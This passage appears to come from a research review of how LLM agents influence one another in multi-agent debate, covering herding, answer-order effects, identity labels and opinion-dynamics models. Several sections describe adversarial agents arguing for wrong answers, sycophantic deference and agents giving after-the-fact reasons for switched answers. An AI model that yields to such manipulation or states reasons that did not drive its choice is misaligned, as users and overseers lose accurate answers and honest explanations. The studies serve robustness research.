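Speaking first does not help in every task. In *CalBench* (2026), agents with private calendars negotiated meeting times. First speakers' schedules were 1.84 points worse than the best possible schedule, and later speakers' were 1.86 points worse, a difference well within chance. Speaking first probably didn't help because an early proposal can't free a slot that another agent has already filled. The order did affect the agents' privacy.

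The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the strongest claim about early answers. It reports on chains of models with at least 70 billion parameters that assessed applications one after another. The agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, and the paper concludes that the first agent's decision passed down the chain unchanged. The agreement rate alone doesn't establish this, because copies of a model often agree without seeing one another's answers. Researchers can't identify a cascade without knowing what the later agents would have decided alone.

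### Early choices in large populations

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

The new version used 168,480 agents running on 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others, and their recommendations served as the measure of each song's intrinsic appeal. Another 16 groups of 720 agents per model took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and eight saw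 the most recommended titles first.

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its intrinsic appeal did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the songs were listed in random order and for all 13 when they were sorted by popularity. Groups running on the same model also ended up with different favourites, as you would expect if small early differences grew.

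In every population, popular songs still tended to be those that agents had liked independently. Later agents were therefore still using their own judgment, so these were not cascades in the strict sense of 1992. Songs with an early lead also had a practical advantage, because a song whose title nobody chose could not gain a recommendation. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear.

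In 15 of the 16 markets in the original experiment, people's choices moved closer to the songs' intrinsic appeal in the second half. The language models' choices did not move consistently, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. The comparison is only approximate because the human participants listened to the music, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked.

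Models that reason at length before answering herded less. With sorted lists, the other models' recommendations diverged 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as the reasoning models' did. More capable models also tended to diverge less, whereas *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports stronger cascades in larger models. The tasks are too different to say which result is more general.

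### The order of answers in a prompt

Order can matter even when all agents answer at the same time, because each prompt still lists the peers' answers one after another. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of that list affects the result. Ten copies of a model answered alone, then read one another's responses and answered once more. In the "Truth Last" condition, the researchers used the answer key to move all correct responses to the end of the list.

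The abstract reports an improvement of up to 22%, but the largest gains in the results are 22.8 and 24.4 percentage points. The table shows accuracy on two sets of reasoning puzzles. "Plain vote" is the most frequent of several independent answers, and MADC is the paper's method for ordering responses without an answer key.

| Model and task | Plain vote | Ordinary debate | Truth Last | MADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
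| Qwen2.5-3B, logical deduction | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometric shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logical deduction | 60.2% | 70.4% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logical deduction | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen-plus, logical deduction | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Truth Last changes only the order of the responses, so its gains suggest that agents give more weight to what they read last. Putting the correct responses first produced lower accuracy, so sorting alone does not help.

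In a further test, late answers had this advantage whether or not they were correct. Zhang and colleagues placed 40 correct responses in a prompt and gradually added up to 40 wrong ones after them, then repeated the test with the wrong responses first. With 40 responses on each side, the outcome tended to favour the side that came last. About 20 late responses were enough to change the outcome half the time against 40 earlier ones, so late responses could outweigh a majority. The test used only three questions and two small Qwen models.

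Outside an experiment, there is no answer key to sort responses by, so Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC) uses agreement as a substitute for correctness. It scores each agent by how many peers gave the same answer and puts the highest-scoring agents last, recalculating the order after every round. In the planet example, the two agents that chose Jupiter each score 1 and the one that chose Saturn scores 0, so the Saturn response comes first in the prompt and the Jupiter responses come last.

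MADC thus gives the most common answer the best position, which helps when that answer is correct but makes the error harder to correct when it is wrong. This is probably why MADC's gains are much smaller than Truth Last's. For Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, MADC raised debate accuracy by 8.8 points but still did worse than a plain vote, which uses the same information about agreement without any debate.

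Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between keeping the peers in a fixed order and shuffling them. This is compatible with Truth Last, because a shuffle places correct answers late on some questions and early on others. Agents could react strongly to position, with the gains and losses in accuracy cancelling out on average. So although the result shows that no arbitrary order is better overall, it can't show that agents ignore order.

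These results are also consistent with the first-speaker advantage. Xu and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues rearranged existing responses, so the content of each response stayed the same. In a sequential debate, however, a different opening can change every later message. The first speaker's answer may then prevail because other agents have repeated it, including in the text that the next agent reads last.

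### Confidence and the presentation of peers

*Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found the opposite order effect within a prompt. Its agents, mostly using the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, changed their answers more often when the prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones. The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. For example, Cho and colleagues mostly described each peer in a line or less, or gave only a count, while the agents of Zhang and colleagues read each peer's full step-by-step solution. Perhaps later text has more influence mainly in long prompts, but neither study tested this.

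Cho and colleagues varied several factors, including order. They began with a single peer and six sets of multiple-choice questions, three factual and three about opinions or social situations. They measured an agent's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer, and used the same list of probabilities to choose the peer's answer.

| Peer's answer | Agents that changed their answer |
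|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | 3% |
| The agent's second choice | 48% |
| An option drawn at random from the agent's probabilities | 33% |
| The option the agent thought least likely | 29% |

Agents changed their answers most often when they had little confidence in their own answer and assigned a high probability to the peer's. Cho and colleagues call the probability an agent assigns to the peer's answer the peer's "perceived confidence", although the peer gave no confidence level. The result shows that agents switch more readily to an answer they already found plausible. On factual questions, seeing a peer pick the agent's second choice lowered accuracy from 49% to 45%.

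Descriptions of the peer had smaller effects. Agents changed 51% of their answers when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when it had only a high school diploma. They changed 55% when the peer was an expert in the question's field and 48% when it was an expert in another field. The figures were 54% for an employer and 52% for an employee.

When an agent had several peers, the best predictor of whether it switched answers was the number who agreed with it minus the number who disagreed. This balance mattered most when the prompt gave percentages and much less when it gave each peer's reasons. On factual questions, agents changed 30% of their answers when they saw reasons and 21% or 22% in the other formats. On the remaining questions, reasons made little difference.

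Finally, Cho and colleagues combined the conditions in groups of five agents. The "strong" version gave peers graduate degrees, included their reasons and listed disagreeing peers first, while the "weak" version gave them high school diplomas, left out the reasons and listed agreeing peers first. On exam questions the model was uncertain about, agents changed 63% of their answers in the strong version and 36% in the weak one. When agents were only told to be agreeable or stubborn, they changed 55% either way.

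The strong version also produced better answers: all five agents were correct on 29% of questions, compared with 16% in the weak version. Weak groups were unanimous more often, but they were unanimously wrong on 53% of questions, compared with 25% for strong groups. The two versions differ in three ways, so the improvement can't be credited to speaking order. The reasons are more likely to be the cause, since asking agents to reason step by step, without any peers, had already raised unanimous correct answers from 4% to 23%.

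## What in a message persuades, and whose message it is said to be

In experiments by Cho and colleagues, agents changed more of their factual answers when they could read their peers' reasons. But a message with reasons is also longer than a bare answer and usually includes the answer more than once. To find out which features of a message persuade, experimenters change one and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

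### Measuring the pull of a message

If its peers lower an agent's confidence in an answer from 95% to 55%, the agent still gives that answer, so counting changed answers misses their influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the probabilities that models assigned to answers. Each group consisted of three copies of one open model with 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Gemma-4-E4B-it. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and requests that a model should grant or refuse.

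The researchers stopped an agent where it was about to name an option and recorded the probability of each one. If the agent had previously answered X and a peer had answered Y, the adoption margin is:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The margin, measured in logits, is negative if the agent favours its own previous answer and positive if it favours the peer's. Suppose Agent 3 gives Saturn a probability of 0.6 and Jupiter 0.2, and after reading Agent 1's message it gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The margin rises from −1.1 to 0.5, a shift of 1.6 logits. The odds of Jupiter against Saturn rise fivefold, from 1:3 to 5:3. Each one-logit increase multiplies these odds by about 2.7, whatever the odds were before.

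### Answers and reasons

To separate the effect of a peer's answer from that of its reasoning, Batra and colleagues took prompts in which at least one peer disagreed with the agent. They showed the agent the peers' full responses, only the final line with the answer, or everything except that line. They compared the agent's margin in each case with its margin when it saw no peers. The table gives the shifts for Qwen3.5-9B in logits.

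| Questions | Full response | Answer only | Reasoning only | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.59 | 1.31 | 69% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 66% |
| Moral judgment | 1.97 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 70% |
| Safety and refusal | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 72% |

A bare answer multiplied the odds in the peer's favour by about 1.8 (a log-odds effect of 0.59), and reasoning without the final line multiplied them by 3.7 (a log-odds effect of 1.31). Reasoning's share is its log-odds effect divided by the sum of the two, so for all questions it is 1.31 ÷ (0.59 + 1.31), or about 69%. The share was 60% in Gemma, and between 66% and 70% on moral questions in all three models.

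The split is only approximate. In Qwen, the sum of the two effects nearly equalled the effect of the full response. In Llama, the full response's effect was 0.69 logits larger than the sum, and in Gemma it was 0.43 logits smaller. Gemma was also much easier to move overall, and a full response shifted it by 5.23 logits.

Removing the last line of a message doesn't always remove the answer. For example, a comparison of rotation periods that finds Jupiter's the shortest still points to Jupiter without its final line. Some of the effect credited to reasoning may therefore come from the answer it contains, since Hu and Qu found that an answer alone can sway a model.

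Hao and colleagues seem to have found that reasoning matters much less, since GPT-4o agents switched only slightly more often when they saw their peers' reasoning as well as their answers. But seeing four votes may already have caused most of the switches that were going to happen. Their comparison also counts only completed switches, whereas the adoption margin includes shifts too small to change an answer.

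### Decisions that come before their reasons

Agents in a debate usually write some reasoning before they give a new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning led to the answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and made the agent answer immediately after reading its peers. If this forced answer matched the one the agent had given after reasoning, the change was recoverable before the agent had written any reasoning. They did the same for agents that had changed their answers in a self-reflection control with the same number of rounds.

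| Model | Recoverable changes, with peers | Recoverable changes, without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes made after reading peers were thus recoverable from the start. The gap between conditions averaged 41 percentage points in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 36 in Gemma even on questions where agents changed answers both with and without peers, so easier questions in one condition do not explain it. Agents also rarely leaned towards a new answer and then reasoned their way back, since 97% to 99% of those that kept their answer already gave it when forced to answer at once.

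Batra and colleagues ran two further checks on Qwen. When they replaced the deleted reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, the gap was still 47 points, so the amount of text does not explain it. When they instead inserted reasoning that the model had written for another question, the gap fell to 5 points. They conclude that text merely resembling reasoning does not preserve the effect. However, the gap narrowed mainly because recoverable changes without peers rose from 22% to 48%, while those with peers fell only from 65% to 53%. This check is hard to interpret because irrelevant reasoning may make an agent more likely to change its previous answer.

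An agent's stated reason for switching can therefore be a justification of a choice it had already made. If Agent 3 writes that Agent 1's figure convinced it, that is only weak evidence that the figure did. Reasoning still mattered in the remaining 35% to 52% of changes made after reading peers, which could not be recovered until the agent had begun to write.

Batra and colleagues also traced the peers' influence inside the models by blocking attention, a mechanism that a language model's layers use to draw on earlier text. Blocking all attention to the disagreeing peers' messages eliminated their effect in Llama and Gemma, but a fifth of it remained in Qwen. Three quarters of Qwen's layers carry information forward in a running summary, which the block did not affect. Blocking attention only at the point where the agent names its option removed at most about 30% of the effect, apparently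 because the model had already taken in most of the influence while processing the text between the peers' messages and that point.

### One agent that decides and five that advise

Agents can also consult peers before forming an answer, as an assistant might when it gathers opinions for a user. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A deciding agent read the question and five pe
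 responses, presented in random order, and then chose an option. Some peers were opponents, instructed to argue for one particular wrong option, while the others just answered the question. Each peer gave a one-sentence reason, except when the experiment varied the length.

The researchers used exam questions from MMLU-Pro, questions about social stereotypes from BBQ, and two tasks from MetaTool: deciding whether a request needs an external tool, and choosing which of ten tools fits a request. Each BBQ question has an ambiguous version, in which the text does not settle the question and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. It also has a clear version with enough information to answer, for example that a man started a fight by throwing a bottle at a bartender.

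In the first experiment, Ko and colleagues varied the number of opponents and ran all six agents on the same model. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right on MMLU-Pro questions in science, engineering and mathematics.

| Model | No opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
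| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 15.2% |

The first opponent lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model. The third, which gave the wrong option a majority, lowered it by 7 to 18 points. This resembles the threshold in Hao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, where the correct answer rarely won until it had at least as many supporters as any single wrong answer.

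The threshold varied with the task and the model. On clear BBQ questions about gender, where the text settles the answer, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 83% to 65% against two opponents and to 40% against three. On the ambiguous version, its accuracy was still 94% against three. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, with 79% accuracy on clear questions and 61% on ambiguous ones against three opponents. Against five opponents on the ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku was still right 42% of the time, while Gemma was never right.

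Three opponents reduced Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 57% to 9% at deciding whether a request needs a tool, but only from 69% to 59% at choosing which tool to use. This is probably because the first task has only two options and the model alone was right little more than half the time. The peers that weren't instructed to mislead must often have been wrong too, and their wrong answers would have matched the opponents'.

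Reasoning at length did not prevent accuracy from falling as the number of opponents grew. Ko and colleagues had o4-mini, a reasoning model, make the decision while facing GPT-4o opponents. On ambiguous questions about race and ethnicity, it was right 99% of the time against two opponents, 67% against three and 28% against five. On clear questions, its accuracy was 99%, 88% and 72%.

The deciding agent never answered alone first, so these results do not measure how often agents abandon a view they already hold. Its prompt also told it to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to combine them into one conclusion, so it was partly following instructions when it sided with the majority. An agent that can see its own earlier answer may be harder to sway.

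### Opponents that run on stronger models

In their second experiment, Ko and colleagues changed the model behind the opponents and kept the deciding agent and the other peers the same. They did not tell the deciding agent which model wrote each message, so any difference came from the text, even though they describe the experiment as a test of perceived expertise. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on all MMLU-Pro questions against three opponents.

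| Opponents' model | Qwen2.5 7B decides | Qwen2.5 14B decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.8% | 31.5% |

The larger Qwen model misled both deciding agents more than the smaller one did. But GPT-4o misled them less than Qwen2.5 14B despite being the stronger model, so capability was not the only factor. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from models in their own family.

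Their tests with Gemma partly support this. On BBQ questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 76% of the time against three copies of itself, 86% against GPT-4o and 93% against the smaller Gemma 3 4B. But Gemma opponents also misled the Qwen agents about as much as Qwen2.5 14B did, so a shared family cannot be the whole explanation. Models may also differ in how forcefully they argue for an answer they would not give themselves, which the experiment did not measure.

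In some conditions, the opponents' size made little or no difference. Replacing three Qwen2.5 7B opponents with the 14B version changed the smaller model's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions by less than one point, although it lowered its accuracy on clear gender questions from 65% to 54%. With only one opponent, Qwen2.5 14B scored about 47% on MMLU-Pro whichever Qwen model it faced.

### Longer arguments and rhetorical style

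People often mistake talkativeness for competence. To test whether language models do too, Ko and colleagues lengthened a single opponent's message from one sentence to three paragraphs. The table shows the results on BBQ questions about gender. The last column, from the experiment on the number of opponents, shows the results when two opponents each wrote one sentence.

| Deciding agent and questions | One sentence | Three paragraphs | Two opponents, one sentence each |
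|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ambiguous | 97.9% | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, clear | 77.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ambiguous | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, clear | 81.4% | 71.9% | 65.1% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that a wordy opponent can be as disruptive as a larger number of opponents. This holds for the smaller model on clear questions, where a three-paragraph argument from one opponent did about as much harm as adding a second opponent. For the larger model, adding a second opponent did more harm. Outside BBQ, the longest arguments lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 points, and some of these differences amount to a few questions.

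The larger model was vulnerable to long arguments only on clear questions. In one example, the text answered the question, but an opponent argued for five sentences that it did not, and the deciding agent agreed. Length itself may not be the cause, because longer arguments can also contain more claims. On clear gender questions, the average argument by a Qwen2.5 14B opponent grew from 53 to 254 words, and the extra words could be new claims as well as padding. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to lengthen an argument without adding claims.

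In the fourth experiment, Ko and colleagues told three opponents to stress their own experience and authority, to present logical reasoning and evidence, or to appeal to emotion, and compared each version with opponents given no style instructions. For Qwen2.5 7B, no style made the opponents more effective, and accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. For Qwen2.5 14B, claims of authority and appeals to logic lowered accuracy in every group of MMLU-Pro subjects. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on clear ones.

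Ko and colleagues infer that more capable models are more sensitive to rhetoric, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for that. The comparison also lacks a neutral baseline, because the opponents without a style were already told to be persuasive, and some of their prompts asked for an authoritative or logical tone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra emphasis and probably understates the effect of style as a whole.

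### An agent's own text

A typical debate prompt also identifies the source of each response, labeling one as the agent's own most recent opinion and the rest as the opinions of other agents.

Batra and colleagues swapped the texts under these labels without changing their wording, so the agent saw a peer's response presented as its own and its own presented as the peer's. Labelling a text as the agent's own shifted the margin towards that text by 0.75 logits in Qwen, 1.09 in Llama and 1.30 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the agent's supposed response from after the peers' responses to before them shifted the margin by no more than 0.03 logits. This is compatible with the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for late responses, because they changed the order of the peers' responses relative to one another.

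An argument therefore persuades an agent more when it is presented as the agent's own. This may help explain why Qwen3.5-4B yielded to its peers much less often when Ni and Zou showed the model its earlier answer.

### The Identity Bias Coefficient

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the same labels by removing them. They put agents in groups of five and had each agent read one peer's response. When the two disagreed, they recorded how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it repeated its own. They call these rates conformity and obstinacy, although the agents also read the peer's reasoning. Their measure Δ is conformity minus obstinacy, so it is positive when agents adopt the peer's answer more often than they keep their own.

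A positive Δ does not prove that the labels matter, since the peer's answer may simply be more convincing. Choi and colleagues therefore ran the debates again with anonymized responses. The prompt listed the agent's own response and the peer's in random order, as the opinions of two numbered agents. The Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) is the change in Δ:

IBC = Δ with labels − Δ without labels

A positive coefficient means that the labels bias the agent toward the peer's response, which Choi and colleagues call sycophancy, and a negative one means a bias toward the agent's own response, which they call self-bias.

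The subtraction comes from a model of belief in which each possible answer has a weight, and the probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. When the agent reads a response, it adds weight to the answer in that response. Suppose Agent 3 starts with a weight of 3 on Saturn and 2 on Jupiter, then adds 1 for its own earlier answer, Saturn, and 2 for a peer's answer, Jupiter. Both answers now have a weight of 4 out of 8, so Δ is zero.

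Without labels the agent cannot tell the responses apart and adds 1.5 for each. Jupiter's probability is then 3.5 ÷ 8 and Saturn's 4.5 ÷ 8, so Δ is −0.125 and the coefficient is 0 − (−0.125) = 0.125. In general:

IBC = (weight added for the peer − weight added for oneself) ÷ total weight

The agent's initial beliefs are the same in both versions, so they cancel out. The model also predicts that Δ without labels will average zero in a homogeneous group, since copies of one language model are equally likely to take either side of a disagreement.

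The table shows the coefficients after one exchange on four sets of questions. The task in HellaSwag is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and the medical questions come from a professional exam.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
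| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels shifted agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions. With labels, the model adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. The bias grew in a second round of debate, but shrank when Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B agents four disagreeing peers instead of one.

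The wording of the prompt may account for part of the coefficient. The labeled version ends with the other agents' opinions, followed immediately by an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". In the anonymized version, the same instruction also covers the agent's own response. An agent that follows the instruction literally would pay more attention to its peer in the labeled version, even if it had no tendency to defer.

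The results for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile. Choi and colleagues found that labels made it more likely to side with its peer, whereas Batra and colleagues found that it gave more weight to a text labelled as its own. Batra and colleagues made the agent choose at once, while Choi and colleagues let it reason first. The studies also differed in the number of peers and in whether they swapped the labels or removed them. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so researchers should not treat identity bias as a fixed trait of a model.

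Some models move towards their peers whether or not those peers are identified. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied the coefficient to Claude, Gemini and GPT agents in a system that analyses democratic discourse. The GPT agents moved towards their peers' average about 2.5 to 3 times as strongly as the Claude agents, even when the peers were anonymous. The paper attributes this mainly to the content of the peers' arguments.

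### Professors and track records

The labels in these experiments show whether a response is the agent's own or a peer's, but not whether the peer is reliable. Batra and colleagues added this information by introducing the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They kept the argument the same. The table shows how far, in logits, each contrast shifted the margin towards the peer's answer.

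| Contrast | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Strong instead of poor track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Professor with poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

A peer's track record influenced all three models more than its title did. Among peers with a poor record, the professor had no detectable advantage over the member of the public with Qwen, and was less persuasive with Llama and Gemma.

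The contrast in track record is stronger than the contrast in status. A poor record is direct evidence that a peer's answers are unreliable, whereas being a member of the public is not. Batra and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the changes that the descriptions produced in the models' internal states to the same size. The record still had more effect than status, by a factor of about 4 in Qwen, 14 in Llama and 1.4 in Gemma. But rescaling does not change what the descriptions mean, and a comparison between a professor and a known crank might have given status more weight.

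In Gemma, a peer's title alone more than doubled the odds in the peer's favour. Cho and colleagues likewise found that a peer's education had a modest effect on GPT-4o-mini.

### What anonymity removes

Anonymizing responses seems to prevent some mistakes. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels identifying who wrote each response, correct Qwen2.5 32B agents switched to a wrong answer after reading a mistaken peer 64% less often on the medical questions, while mistaken agents corrected themselves after reading a correct peer only 15% less often. The rate of switching to a wrong answer also fell more than the rate of correction in most other combinations of model and task.

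The groups' accuracy still stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues argue that this is expected, because removing a name adds no evidence about the question. In their model, copies with the same beliefs are as likely to pull one another towards an answer as away from it, so the expected probability of the correct answer does not change. In practice, one more correct answer also often doesn't change the majority vote.

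Anonymity can change the tone of an exchange without a measurable effect on its result. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested debate between two Claude 4 Sonnet agents on 50 data-cleaning tasks. One agent proposed corrections and the other criticised them. In the paper's examples, the critic softened its objections when the prompt named the other agent's role, and rejected faulty steps outright when it did not. The agents got 91.5% of table cells right with names and 89.8% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

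Removing names could also do harm if the names helped agents judge whom to trust. They give no such help in a group without assigned roles where every peer is a copy of the same model. Choi and colleagues tested for this harm in a group of Qwen2.5 7B agents with different personas, again on the medical questions. Removing the labels cut the rate at which agents adopted a peer's answers by about a third, from 52% to 35% for a peer with a doctor persona and from 64% to 43% for a general assistant.

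That test could not have detected a loss of useful information, because the labels carried hardly any. The doctor and the assistant were each right about 80% of the time alone, and agents had followed the assistant more often even when they could see the labels. The sample may also have been very small, since the published rates are consistent with as few as 23 cases for the doctor and 14 for the assistant. A proper test needs peers whose accuracy differs, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work.

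The experiments with track records suggest that a designer could avoid the trade-off by leaving names and titles out of the prompt and stating how often each peer has been right on similar questions. All three models responded strongly to this information. The records would have to be accurate. Batra and colleagues made up the records in their prompts, and the agents gave them weight although they could not check them, so an inflated record would probably persuade as well as an accurate one.

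## Confidence, stubbornness and each agent's share of the outcome

A label or a track record changes how an agent responds to a single message. These responses accumulate over several rounds, and an agent that sways one peer can influence others through that peer. Two mathematical models, both older than language models, combine these effects to calculate each agent's share of influence over the outcome. They represent a view as a number, such as the probability an agent gives to the answer "Jupiter", and leave out the wording of the messages.

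### How views combine over several rounds

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which each agent repeatedly replaces its view with a weighted average of its own and its peers' current views. The weights never change. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through peers, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own view, all the agents converge on the same weighted average of their initial views. An agent's initial view counts for more in that average if its peers give it more weight, especially if those peers' views also count for a lot.

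An agent also has more influence on the outcome if it is slow to change its view. Suppose Agent 1 gives its own current view a weight of 0.6, Agents 2 and 3 each give theirs 0.1, and each agent divides the remaining weight equally between its two peers. Agent 1 then has a 0.53 share in the consensus, and the other two split the remaining 0.47.

In DeGroot's model, agents use their initial views only in the first round of averaging. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in 1990 in which each agent keeps returning to its initial view:

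new view = γ × initial view + (1 − γ) × [α × current view + (1 − α) × weighted average of peers' views]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness and α is its retention of its current view, both between 0 and 1. An agent with high retention moves slowly but can end up far from its initial view, whereas stubbornness pulls an agent back toward that view in every round. If γ is zero for every agent, the model reduces to DeGroot's.

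*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that views in this model also settle if the agents are connected and at least one is stubborn. The agents may end up disagreeing, but each final view is still a weighted average of the initial views. The group's view is the average of the final views, and each agent's influence share is the weight of its initial view in the group's view.

### One stubborn agent among three

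Suppose three agents have narrowed the planet question down to Jupiter and Saturn. Agent 1 gives Jupiter a probability of 0.2, and Agents 2 and 3 each give it 0.8. Agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.6 and the others 0.1. No agent retains its current view (α = 0), and each weighs its two peers equally. The table shows the probability of Jupiter.

| | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3, each | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
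| Initial view | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After 1 round | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Final value | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The group starts with a two-to-one majority for Jupiter and ends up unanimous for Saturn. To calculate the shares, write s for an initial view and x for a final one. Once the views have settled, another round changes nothing, so:

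x₁ = 0.6 s₁ + 0.2 (x₂ + x₃)

x₂ = 0.1 s₂ + 0.45 (x₁ + x₃)

x₃ = 0.1 s₃ + 0.45 (x₁ + x₂)

We can isolate Agent 1's share by setting s₁ to 1 and the other initial views to 0. The equations then give x₁ = 0.892 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.730, which average 0.784. Agent 1's share is therefore about 0.78, and its peers have about 0.11 each. As a check, 0.784 × 0.2 + 0.216 × 0.8 = 0.33, which matches the final average in the table.

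For any number of agents n, the shares are:

shares = (1/n) 1ᵀ (I − H)⁻¹ Γ, where H = (I − Γ)(A + (I − A)W)

Γ and A are matrices with the agents' stubbornness and retention on the diagonal, and W holds the weights the agents give their peers. I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The inverse equals the sum I + H + H² + …, which adds up the influence an initial view has directly, after one further update, after two, and so on.

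Stubbornness raises an agent's share only if its peers are less stubborn. If all three agents had a stubbornness of 0.6, each would have a share of one third. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent that never changes its view eventually determines the views of all connected peers if those peers have no attachment to their own initial views.

The formula describes where the views would settle, but real debates may stop before then. In the example, Agent 1's share is 0.71 after five rounds.

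### Five agents over five rounds

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to debates among language models. Five agents debated for five rounds, each reading all the others' messages. All five agents in a debate used the same model, either GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5 14B or Qwen2.5 72B. The experiments used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 from BBQ and 100 from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and everything was run three times.

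In some groups, all agents had the same instructions. In others, they had different roles (such as doctor or careless student), communication styles (such as concise or emotional) or fields of expertise. Each agent gave a probability for every option. Bause and colleagues write in one place that agents exchange these probabilities and in another that agents do not communicate them explicitly, so it is unclear whether peers saw an agent's confidence as a number.

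For each question, the researchers then found the values of stubbornness, retention and peer weights that best reproduced how the probabilities changed. The fit was close, with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points per option. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match, averaged 0.047. On MMLU-Pro with identical instructions, it was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.028 for the larger Qwen model.

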